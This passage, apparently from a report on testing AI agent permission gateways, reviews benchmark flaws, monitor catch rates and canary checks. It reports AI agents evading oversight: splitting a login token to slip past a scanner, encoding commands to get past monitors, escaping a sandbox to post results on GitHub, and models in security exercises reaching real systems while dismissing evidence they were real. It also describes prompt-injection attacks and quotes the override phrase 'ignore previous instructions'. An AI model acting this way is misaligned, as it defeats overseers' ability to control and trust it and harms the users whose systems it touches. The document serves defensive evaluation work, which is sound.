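The scoring program can be wrong even when the cases are suitable and the tools are realistic. Yu and colleagues tested their rules on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides hostile instructions in a simulated bank, chat workspace, travel service and office suite. They recorded both AgentDojo's score and whether a harmful call went through.

With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, AgentDojo scored 21 attacks as successful despite the gateway, but in 19 of them no malicious call had run. The difference was largest in the chat workspace, where the reported success rate was 10.5% and the executed rate was zero. All eleven reported successes there came from one attack, which told the agent to invite an outsider, add them to a channel and then remove them. AgentDojo scores this attack by the calls the agent issues, including those the gateway refuses, so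 the result depends on the agent's persistence as well as the gateway. Llama kept trying after each refusal until it had issued all three calls. Gemma, the other model tested, never issued all three, so its reported rate with the same rules was zero.

Two more of the 21 were runs in the office suite that ended because the conversation grew too long. The gateway had refused all 82 changes the agent attempted, but AgentDojo's software records a run that ends this way as a successful attack. In another six, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend something in its reply, which involves no tool call for a gateway to stop.

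The scoring also missed some harm. In the simulated bank, Llama's reported attack success rate was zero, yet in 11 of 140 runs the agent followed a hostile instruction to send money. The payments, which totaled $41,250 in simulated money, went to people the user had paid before, so the rules allowed them. AgentDojo did not count them because the attacker's account received nothing. In eight of the 560 office runs, the agent followed an attacker's instructions to delete emails, and the user lost 37 in total. AgentDojo did not count these deletions either, because the attacks failed to reach their main goal.

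Sometimes the gateway and the scoring program share a mistake. In a simulated airline office, Yu and colleagues' rules refused to let customers with basic-economy tickets change cabin while keeping their flights, although the written policy allows it. The scoring program contained a hand-written rule with the same error, so comparing the two could not reveal it. They found the mistake when they asked a language model to review refused calls against the policy itself. If the same person had written the gateway's rules and the answer key, and nobody else had reviewed the refusals, the test would have confirmed the misreading.

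A gateway can also achieve a low rate of successful attacks by blocking almost everything. Ray's strict gate, which blocked 78% of all calls, cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. A gate that blocked the same share of calls at random would have left about ten successes, if each attack depended on a single call and the agent never retried. So the judge was probably better than chance at picking out attacks, but by much less than the fall from 45 to 4 suggests.

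Yu and colleagues found the same trade-off in the chat workspace. With Gemma as the agent, their rules reduced successful attacks from 70.5% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. The rules blocked actions on any channel, person or web address that the user had not named, and many tasks required the agent to find these in messages. In the simulated travel service, the share of tasks completed fell by only five points. A test that includes only attacks would not have measured these drops in task completion. Ray recommends that developers report the miss rate and the false block rate at the setting they intend to use, and rerun whole tasks with and without the gate.

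### Faults that a simulation can hide

A simulated tool contains only the behaviour that its author thought to include. This matters most for faults that depend on timing or on exact details of the real system. Suppose an agent reads that a dataset has passed its checks and decides to publish it, but a colleague marks the data as faulty before the command arrives. A guard at the database can prevent the mistake by refusing the command if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it.

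In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested guards of this kind in a simulator and then on a real PostgreSQL database, using 3,456 actions proposed by three language models. In the simulator, no guard allowed an unsafe change. On the database, one guard allowed unsafe changes in 4.9% of decisions. It took the expected version number from the agent's request, but the agents sometimes wrote the wrong number, and one model did so in 43.7% of its proposals. If a colleague's change happened to bring the record up to that wrong number, the guard found a match and allowed the command. A guard that used the number recorded by the surrounding software allowed no unsafe changes.

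Zheng and colleagues also used the database to measure how often the guards blocked harmless actions. The version guard with the reliable number blocked 80% of actions when the colleague's change was harmless, such as an update to an audit record. A different guard, which rechecked the conditions that made the action safe, blocked none of these and stopped every dangerous change it was designed for. But when they added five hazards outside its list of conditions, it missed all five, a weakness that testing only the listed conditions would not have revealed.

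A small mismatch between a rule and a tool can disable a check. One of Yu and colleagues' early rule sets looked for a field called "recipient" in every outgoing message, but the email tool in two of the simulated workplaces called it "recipients". The rule loaded without error and never refused anything. They found the problem because their rules had to work with AgentDojo's unmodified tools. A tester who writes simulated tools to fit the gateway could give the field the expected name, pass the test and leave the live email tool unprotected.

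The same thing can happen when a tester simulates part of the gateway. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a gateway that turns the user's request into a certificate stating what the agent may do, then checks each call against it. When they supplied correct certificates in advance, their combined measure of unsafe exposure fell from 1 to 0. In full runs with language models, the gateway accepted unsafe requests at rates of 9% to 27%, though it held all of these as drafts and carried none of them out. The test with supplied certificates checks whether the gateway obeys a correct certificate, while the full runs include the harder job of working out what the user wanted, which is also where auto mode's classifier makes most of its mistakes.

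### Familiar tests and unfamiliar attacks

Public test sets make it easier to compare products, but developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models, which screen text for harmful content, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and on a set of new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored lower on the public prompts, but its score dropped by only 6.5 points on the new ones.

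The score may have dropped because Qwen3Guard had been trained on some of the public prompts. The drop could also reflect a difference between the prompts, since the new ones placed harmful requests in an innocent-looking context, while the public ones were openly harmful. These causes cannot be separated using the scores alone, but in either case 91.0% was a poor prediction of how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks.

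Those guards screen chat messages, so using them on agents changes the setting again. *AgentDoG* (2026) tested existing guard models on records of agents using tools over many steps, and general-purpose models did significantly better than the guards. One guard, ShieldGemma, detected fewer than 10% of the unsafe records. The guards probably did worse because developers had trained many of them on single prompts and short conversations.

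Testers can reduce the problem by keeping some cases private and writing new ones after the developer has frozen the version under test. AmPermBench will become less useful in this respect over time, because Ji and colleagues published all 128 prompts and their answers, and later models may have learned from them.

Network security had a similar problem. In 1998 and 1999, a laboratory at MIT produced test data for intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. It simulated the traffic of an air force base and added labeled attacks, and researchers used the data for many years. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that the laboratory had not shown that its background traffic resembled real traffic, so the false alarm rates might mean little. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network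 Anomaly Detection*, found traces of the simulation that gave the attacks away. Each packet carries a counter that limits how far it can travel. In the simulated data, the values 126 and 253 appeared only in attack traffic, while most ordinary packets had 127 or 254. A detector could use this difference to score well without learning anything about attacks.

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why companies seldom used machine-learning detectors that had done well in research. They argued that this was partly because these methods are better at recognising things that resemble their training examples than at finding something new. They also pointed to the serious consequences of errors and to the variety of real traffic, which a small laboratory network does not reproduce. They advised researchers to find out why a detector gets its results, including the correct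 ones. For an agent gateway, this means checking why it blocked planted actions as well as why it missed them. If the classifier blocks a planted action because a file is called "test-secret", the block is little evidence of how it would treat a real secret.

### When the simulated world was real

Running tests offline is meant to ensure that an action the gateway misses harms nobody, but this protection failed in several cases disclosed in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security exercises, all built by the same partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards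 that accompany released versions.

Anthropic did not notice the incidents at the time. It disclosed three of them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30 after a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious. In a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so it was not a failure of isolation.

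Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. Researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in its transcript, with clearer evidence that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

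This risk is especially high in gateway tests, because the tester expects some dangerous actions to get through. If AmPermBench's simulated commands had been connected to real systems, about four in five of the agent's dangerous actions would have taken effect. The network has to block outside connections, because telling the agent that it is in a simulation does not contain it. The tester can check the block before each run by attempting an outside connection and confirming that it fails. Test accounts should also have credentials that do not work anywhere else.

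The transcripts gave Anthropic a rare chance to test auto mode on dangerous actions against real systems. Its classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, and Anthropic believes this would have stopped both attacks. In the third incident, which involved an internal research model, it would have blocked only 7%. That transcript looked much like an ordinary security exercise, and under auto mode's instructions, the classifier should not block such an exercise's intended activities. The appearance of a test can therefore mislead a gateway much as it can mislead an agent.

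The incidents also support Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's prose from the classifier. A separate monitor that reviewed transcripts afterward flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said, correctly this time, that at least part of the situation was fake. The rates may therefore overstate how often the models would act this way in the real world, especially as the program running the exercise was set up to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also does not know how often deployed models face an impossible task with unclear permission, so it cannot use these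 rates to estimate how many incidents to expect.

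## What observing live traffic reveals

Live traffic involves real tools, users and stakes, so operators do not have to worry about whether a simulation is realistic. But the actions are not labeled as safe or dangerous, so someone has to work out afterwards which ones were dangerous, and most monitoring methods bring only some actions to anyone's attention.

### Ways of watching a gate at work

In shadow mode, the gateway judges each action and records a verdict that has no effect. The agent still relies on the existing safeguard, such as asking its user for approval, and the operator later compares the verdicts with the users' decisions and the actions' outcomes. OpenAI did something close to this with Auto-review, the gate in its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that Auto-review accepted 99.1%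 of the actions that users had approved in a sample of internal sessions. The other 0.9% is roughly an upper limit on its false block rate, because users who approve by habit let through some dangerous actions that should be blocked.

Shadow mode lets the operator see what happens after actions the gateway would have blocked. Once the gateway enforces its verdicts, blocked actions have no consequences to inspect. But in shadow mode the gateway protects nobody, and the operator can't see how the agent would react to a block. Anthropic gathered some evidence of such reactions when it replayed auto mode's classifier over its 2026 cybersecurity incidents. In a limited number of runs, it restarted the models from points where the classifier would have stopped them. Claude Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again, while Claude Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real company.

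In a random audit, a reviewer looks for misses by checking a random sample of all the actions the gateway allowed. But the reviewer may need to see the whole session to judge a single action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal agent whose use of a login token had triggered a scanner. The agent then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran. A reviewer who saw only one of those steps could easily have passed it.

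A stronger model can read far more than human auditors can and can consider what happened after each action. It can find both false blocks and misses, except where it makes the same mistake as the gateway. In Anthropic's wider search for cybersecurity incidents, a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts to Claude for review. Anthropic also tested its routine monitor on three of the incidents. The monitor would have flagged the one involving an internal research model, but probably only because that model had written about the harm.

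Overrides and complaints mostly reveal false blocks. When people still approve actions by hand, their refusals can also provide examples of dangerous actions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They probably read the plans more carefully, so a list of refused commands likely omits many that should have been refused.

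Incident logs contain the misses that somebody noticed, and new kinds of failure tend to turn up there. In the same July 2026 account, OpenAI describes a model built for very long tasks that was instructed to post its results only to an internal chat channel. The public benchmark it was working on called for results to be posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI's evaluations had not captured such behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows whole sessions.

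OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations with the new safeguards. These caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the agent was allowed to kill on its machine if it had not timed out. When validating a gateway, this counts as a missed dangerous action regardless of the damage done.

### False blocks on 10,000 real calls

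Anthropic's results for its employees' 10,000 calls and the 52 overeager actions break down by stage as follows:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The full classifier blocked about 40 of the 10,000 calls. If the calls are independent, the 95% interval for the false block rate is about 0.3% to 0.5%. Calls from the same session resemble each other, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger, but the estimate is still precise by the standards of gateway testing.

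Mislabelling also has little effect on this estimate of the false block rate. At a base rate of one in 100,000, a sample of this size would usually contain no dangerous calls, so counting every block as a mistake gives an almost exact result. Even if ten of the calls had been dangerous and the classifier had blocked all ten, the false block rate would fall only from 0.4% to 0.3%.

The table also shows that, of the calls the first stage flagged, the second stage released about 95% of the harmless ones but about 11% of the dangerous ones. Without the second stage, the gateway would have blocked one in twelve harmless calls.

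Comparing such rates between products requires knowing which calls each developer counted. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review checked the other 720 and denied seven. The agent then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The seven denials were 0.07% of all actions but about 1% of those Auto-review checked. Block rates also depend on the type of work. In AmPermBench, auto mode's classifier blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it checked.

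The number of blocks is a poor measure of how much danger there was. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But with a false block rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would produce that figure if a typical session had 26 calls. Someone would have to read the denied actions to find out how many were dangerous.

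Live records also show how much activity bypasses the check. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. In June 2026, 5% of active terminal users had a standing rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had one nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. Auto mode sets these broad rules aside. These figures describe all traffic, but coverage is the share of *dangerous* actions that reach the check. That share could differ a lot from the share for all traffic if people turn checks off for their riskiest work, or only for their safest.

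### Where the 52 dangerous actions came from

Anthropic's 52 cases are actions that an employee refused or a later review flagged, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. For example, if a user glances at a request to cancel a colleague's job and approves it, and the colleague assumes the job crashed, the action would not be included.

The set therefore leans towards dangers that a person can recognise from the command, such as overwriting shared history. A classifier probably finds those easier too, and if so, 17% is too low for overeager actions as a whole. In AmPermBench, the classifier had a 70.3% miss rate on the actions it checked, which fits this explanation because most of the danger there came from choosing the wrong one of several similar targets.

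The 17% figure may also be low because Anthropic adjusted the first stage on this same set to catch more of the cases, and compared different inputs for the classifier on its overeagerness test set. Classifiers tend to do better on examples used to tune them than on new ones. The effect may be small, because most of the misses happened in the second stage, but measuring it would require new cases.

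The 52 also can't be used to calculate a base rate, which would require knowing how many calls were made in all the sessions they came from and how many dangerous actions nobody recognised.

### Flagged sessions with and without auto mode

Anthropic has also compared outcomes in manually approved and auto mode sessions of Claude Code in real use. Between May and June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions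 and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, so the share of all sessions that contained such harm also depends on how often the pipeline flags each kind of session. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Manual approval would then look slightly safer. The ranking reverses if the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Neither group includes harm that the pipeline did not flag.

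Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode did not become the default until August. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. If users followed that advice, the manual group had more sessions in which an agent could delete a live database, so it would show more serious harm even if both kinds of check were equally good. The bias could also run the other way, since people may leave auto mode working for hours on tasks with more opportunities for damage.

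Using a model as the grader matters most for the second scale. In most of its known misses, the classifier inferred consent too readily. If the grader makes the same mistake, it will mark the resulting harm as requested and the case will be left out of the 2.4%. This shared error would not systematically help the manual group, where a person made the decision. Having people grade a sample of sessions without being told which mode was in use would test for this, though they could often guess the mode from the denials in the transcript.

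The study included only accounts that share data. This seems less damaging to the comparison, because it applied to both groups, but it limits how far the percentages apply to companies that keep their data private. Anthropic gave no session counts, so readers cannot calculate how much of the gap might be due to chance.

The study makes it plausible that auto mode does at least as well as users who approve nearly everything. The study's 2.4% is a share of sessions rather than of dangerous actions, so it is not a miss rate. Randomly assigning the mode within the same teams would remove the largest doubt about the comparison.

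### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI published the largest account of this kind of observation in March 2026. Its monitor, which was GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, reviews sessions of the company's internal coding agents after the agents have acted. It has access to the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups.

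SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many from staff deliberately testing the system. Safety and security staff reviewed the alerts. The behaviour OpenAI found included agents encoding commands to get past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet.

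OpenAI also checked the monitor against employee reports, and it had flagged every interaction that employees independently reported. If there were 20 such reports, and they were a random sample of all misbehaviour, catching all 20 would put the monitor's miss rate below 14% with 95% confidence. But employees report what they notice, and *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, objects that the match means little if they catch only obvious cases. It recommends that companies publish the share of realistic synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, and the share that reviewers then escalate. A later filter may still remove a transcript that the monitor flags.

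The absence of top-level alerts has a similar limit. Zero alerts in 10 million sessions would put the rate of sessions that trigger one below 3 in 10 million. But if the monitor catches only one in a hundred of the sessions that should trigger an alert, the true rate of those sessions could be as high as 3 in 100,000. A catch rate that low is plausible. Anthropic's own monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor could read the model's mistaken claims that everything was simulated.

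Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI tested Auto-review's safety on synthetic cases because internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations. It used real traffic to assess usability, not to measure misses. In production, OpenAI tracks approval and rejection rates, delays, user overrides and frequently flagged commands, all of which can reveal unnecessary friction. It looks for missed safety problems through red-teaming by people and by AI.

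### How often attacks occur in the wild

A measured base rate of attacks would help an operator interpret a month with few or no detections. The best counts so far concern instructions planted on web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of an October 2025 archive of the public web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They checked the matches, partly in groups, to exclude tutorials and news articles. That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

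Site operators had placed about 81% of these instructions on their own sites, and most were not attempts to take over an agent for profit. In a larger set that included two other sources, common aims were to protect content from AI systems, identify automated visitors and improve someone's reputation. The most widespread template was an instruction to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing such instructions. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models given plain text, but was 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the structure of the page.

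If about 1% of encounters succeed, an agent reading random pages would comply with a planted instruction about once in 12 million pages, and usually nothing dangerous would follow. But agents do not read pages at random, and attackers can put instructions where a particular agent will look, such as in an email or a job application. The search also finds only familiar phrases, so it would miss an instruction worded as an ordinary remark. The count is therefore a lower bound, probably least complete for careful attacks.

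Google searched the same public archive and reported in April 2026 that most of what it found was unsophisticated, including pranks and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A few aimed to steal data, and some instructed agents to delete all the files on a user's machine. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, so a base rate from autumn 2025 may already be too low, even for the kinds of instruction that such searches can find.

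The evidence on harm without an attacker comes mainly from incident reports. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after corrections, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. Typically the agent was doing its assigned task when it ran into an ordinary hazard, such as a test suite connected to a live database.

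The collected incidents are useful evidence about the mix of dangers, and they support giving overeagerness and honest mistakes a large share of any test. The proportions may still be skewed, because a company is much more likely to notice a deleted database than a successful data theft. The collection also can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many actions they took over the same period or how many harmful ones never became public.

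Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, each with a matched version that lacked only the reported cause. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard present and in at most 1% without it. An operator can therefore address part of the base-rate question by looking for hazards before they cause accidents, for example by counting the test suites that connect to its live databases.

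### Why misses stay hidden

Live observation measures false blocks well because harmless calls are plentiful and people can review every blocked call. Misses, the attacks that the gateway allows, are few, and they sit among the allowed calls, which hardly anyone checks. Medical researchers call this problem "verification bias". For example, if doctors order biopsies only for patients who screen positive, cancers among the other patients go uncounted, and the screening test appears to miss fewer cancers than it does.

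The size of the error is easy to calculate. Let m be the gateway's true miss rate and q the share of misses that someone notices, and suppose that reviewers recognise every dangerous action among the blocked calls. The miss rate they calculate from known cases is:

apparent miss rate = mq / (1 − m + mq)

Suppose a gateway faces 1,000 dangerous actions, blocks 830 and misses 170. If staff notice one miss in ten, they know of 17, and the apparent miss rate is 17 out of 847, or 2%. If they watch more closely and notice half the misses, the apparent rate rises to 9.3%, though the gateway has not changed. An operator who judges the gateway by this number would think it had become much worse and might blame the latest update.

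Auditors can estimate how many attacks the gateway misses by reviewing a random sample of allowed calls, including ones that look harmless, and recording each call's chance of selection. A miss that had a one in 1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 misses in the estimate. The estimate is unbiased if every allowed call has some chance of selection and the reviewer recognises every miss in the sample. Auditors can therefore sample the calls most likely to be misses more heavily without biasing the estimate.

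In auto mode, an obvious place to concentrate auditing is on the calls that the first stage flagged and the second stage released. If the rates on Anthropic's two samples held generally, those calls would make up about 8% of traffic and contain about 61% of the misses. If ten of a million daily calls were dangerous, an auditor would find one miss per 78,000 released calls, compared with one per 586,000 when sampling randomly from all allowed calls. An auditor reviewing 1,000 released calls a day would still need about 11 weeks on average to find a miss. The other 39% of the misses would be among the calls that the first stage allowed, at a rate of about one in 1.4 million.

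## Canary actions with a known correct answer

When a gateway blocks nothing for a day, its operator cannot tell from that alone whether the agents behaved well or the check stopped running. The operator can find out by sending the live gateway a canary action, which is an action whose correct verdict is known in advance. If the gateway returns a different verdict or none, something is wrong.

Canary actions are named after the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas, but engineers also use the word "canary" for other things. A canary release is a new version of a program that goes to a few users first. A canary token is bait, such as a fake password, that raises an alarm when an intruder uses it. GitHub Next's *Canary* is a gate that screens untrusted text before an agent reads it.

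### The antivirus test file

Antivirus software has had a standard canary since the early 1990s. The EICAR test file, named after a European antivirus institute, is a 68-character string that most scanners treat as a virus, but it only prints a message when run. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* likens testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

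*Giving the EICAR Test File Some Teeth* (Abrams, 1999) recommends making copies of the file with different extensions, packing some into archives, embedding others in documents and sending some by email, so that each copy tests one route by which a virus could arrive. Abrams discovered by accident that one scanner skipped any directory whose name consisted only of an extension, and he added that case to his set. He also used the file to check where alerts went. While testing a product at Microsoft, he set it to notify "the administrator", expecting to receive the alert himself, but it appeared on a colleague's screen.

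Abrams also explained that detecting the file does not show that a scanner's virus patterns are current or even loaded. A scanner whose list of known viruses is four years out of date still detects it, and at least one product stored the test file's pattern separately from its virus patterns, so it could pass with no virus patterns loaded. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from the industry standards body AMTSO, therefore describes the file as an installation check that should not be used to test how well products detect real malware.

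Regular checks of this kind are now an established security practice. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a US government catalogue, includes a check in which an organisation introduces harmless test code at set intervals, then verifies that its security software detects the code and that an incident report follows.

### Designing a canary for a gateway

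A script is usually the best way to send a canary to an agent gateway, because a real agent might decline to attempt the forbidden action, leaving the gateway nothing to check. The script has to use the same connection and the same kind of credentials as the agent. For a gate like auto mode, it also has to supply a conversation.

The forbidden action should be so blatant that a working classifier blocks it almost every time. It should also be one that only the classifier would block. If a fixed rule stops it first, the canary test will still pass when the classifier is down. Antivirus vendors have a similar test file, CloudCar, that only a product's online service can detect. According to AMTSO, a scanner must flag the file when connected to the internet and ignore it when disconnected.

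A canary action needs a target that cannot be harmed, because the gateway may fail the test. HOL's *Canary Commons*, a set of 100 test cases meant for isolated systems, directs its fake data thefts to "example.invalid", an address reserved so that it never leads anywhere. On a live system, the target can be an empty folder or an account that belongs to the company.

Testers should pair each forbidden action with a harmless one that the gateway must allow. Otherwise a broken connection, which stops everything, would look like a perfect gateway. Arpashree's guide for the security vendor Akto, *How to Validate AI Agent Guardrails in Production*, gives the example of a support agent that may read a ticket but not delete it. The tester sends both requests with unique identifiers, then searches the ticket system's own log. The test passes only if the log contains the read request but not the delete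 request. A "blocked" message from the gateway is not enough, because some gateways issue an alert and still let the action run.

The script also has to read the verdict rather than only check for errors. When a safety classifier on Anthropic's servers stops a Claude response, the refusal arrives as a technically successful reply, so Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that software that only counts errors will miss it. Arpashree also recommends switching off the gateway in a separate copy of the system and confirming that the canary fails.

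### One probe for each route

A single pair of canaries tests only the route it takes. In January 2026, customers reported that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was ignoring a rule meant to stop it from processing emails marked confidential. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) explains that the rule failed for the Sent Items and Drafts folders but apparently worked everywhere else. After the fix, the site's author marked an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" as confidential and asked Copilot about it, and Copilot correctly withheld the contents. Before the fix, the same test would have passed in the inbox and failed in Sent Items.

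Suppose an online shop lets its customer-service agent refund up to $200 without approval. At first the agent reached the payment service by two routes, one for chats and one for emails, both through the gateway. In June another team added a returns workflow and connected it directly to the payment service with its own key. Every hour, a script uses each route to request a $5,000 refund and a $1 refund for a test customer whose bank account belongs to the shop.

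| Route | Refund requested | Gateway's log | Payment service's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | $5,000 | Blocked | Nothing |
| Chat | $1 | Allowed | Paid |
| Email | $5,000 | Blocked | Nothing |
| Email | $1 | Allowed | Paid |
| Returns workflow | $5,000 | Nothing | Paid |
| Returns workflow | $1 | Nothing | Paid |

The payment service paid $5,000 through the returns workflow, but the gateway has no record of the request, so the fault is a gap in the gateway's coverage. If the gateway had logged the request as allowed, the engineer would look for a mistake in its rules or classifier instead. An offline test of the same gateway could have given a perfect score, because the gateway blocks every large refund request it receives.

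The script found the gap only because somebody had put the returns workflow on its list, but a team that bypasses the gateway may not have told anyone. Agents also find routes that nobody built. In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, Greenberg retells a conference story about an agent that had no email tool, so it wrote a script that sent the message through Outlook from the employee's own account. He advises listing every way an agent could perform a given action, including the command line, a browser where the user is already signed in, and any stored keys. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) warns that a background task may also be able to bypass the gateway.

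The shop can check its list of routes against the payment service's log. Any refund there without a matching verdict from the gateway must have come by another route or from a member of staff. This check finds only routes that someone has already used. A more complete remedy is for the payment service itself to reject any refund from an agent that lacks the gateway's approval, in line with Greenberg's advice. The $5,000 canary would then fail on every route, listed or not.

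### How often to send canaries

If a script sends a canary every *h* hours and the check can fail at any moment, a failure goes unnoticed for *h*/2 hours on average and *h* hours at most. The average is 12 hours with a daily canary. In that time, a company with 10 dangerous actions a day and a gateway that fails open would let about five through unchecked. With hourly canaries, the average falls to half an hour, and the same company would let through about one unchecked dangerous action for every five failures of the check.

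A short failure can begin and end between two canaries. The chance of catching it is its length divided by the interval between canaries, so hourly canaries catch a 20-minute outage one time in three.

Intermittent failures take longer to detect. If 2% of the calls on a route skip the check at random, the chance that *n* canaries all receive a verdict is 0.98^*n*. This falls below 5% at 149 canaries, and each route needs its own set. Sending 149 canaries on a route takes about six days at one an hour, or about five months at one a day.

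However, checks may not be skipped at random. AI in Testing Daily's *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026) reports a load test with 64 simultaneous users in which routine clearing of the server's memory caused 18.38% of safety checks to be dropped. At that rate, 15 canaries give a 95% chance of detecting the problem, but only if they arrive while the server is busy. If the server is that busy for two hours a day, hourly canaries would take about a week to reach that chance. A canary sent at 3 a.m. every day might never reveal the problem. Sending canaries at random times, with extra ones at peak hours, avoids this.

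Frequent canaries also produce false alarms. If the classifier wrongly blocked harmless canaries at auto mode's measured rate of 0.4%, the shop's 72 harmless canaries a day would cause a false alarm every three or four days. An engineer who repeats a failed canary, sees it pass and dismisses the failure will also dismiss the 2% fault. It is better to look up the original request in the gateway's log, where a verdict means the classifier made a mistake and no verdict means the call skipped the check.

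### Keeping test events out of the records

Canaries soon outnumber real attacks. Suppose the gateway stops an average of 8.3 out of 10 real dangerous actions a day, an 83% detection rate, and also blocks 72 forbidden canaries. If the operator counts the canaries with the real actions, the detection rate appears to be 98%. Canaries would also show up in the shop's finance records, as dozens of $1 refunds a day to a customer who never bought anything.

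To keep canaries out of incident statistics and business reports, the script can record each one in a register before sending it, with a unique identifier, the route and the expected verdict. The statistics and reports then leave out every event whose identifier is in the register, while the original logs keep them all. The register also helps detect canaries that never arrived, which would otherwise look like successful blocks. The gateway should have no access to the register.

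Filtering by exact identifier is safer than filtering by a recognisable tag, because an attacker can copy a tag. AMTSO describes a worm that began with the EICAR string, so many scanners reported it as the harmless test file. In 2003 EICAR tightened the test file's definition so that only blank characters may follow the string and the whole file may be at most 128 characters long.

Some canaries have lasting effects, such as the $1 refunds and any forbidden action that got through, so the script has to reverse them. Dreadnode's *Honeytoken Probing (RCE & Data Exfil)* documents a tool for testing agents with bait. The tool does not let a tester close an assessment while any of its bait is still active, and a separate program removes whatever a crashed run has left.

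Canaries can also change how a gateway treats real work. Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row, so each canary needs its own session. Someone who receives 72 test alerts a day will stop reading them, so a program can confirm that most of them reach the alert queue, and only an occasional one needs to reach the person on duty. These alerts test only delivery, so planted incidents are needed to test whether that person would recognise a realistic incident.

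### Canaries that a gateway recognises

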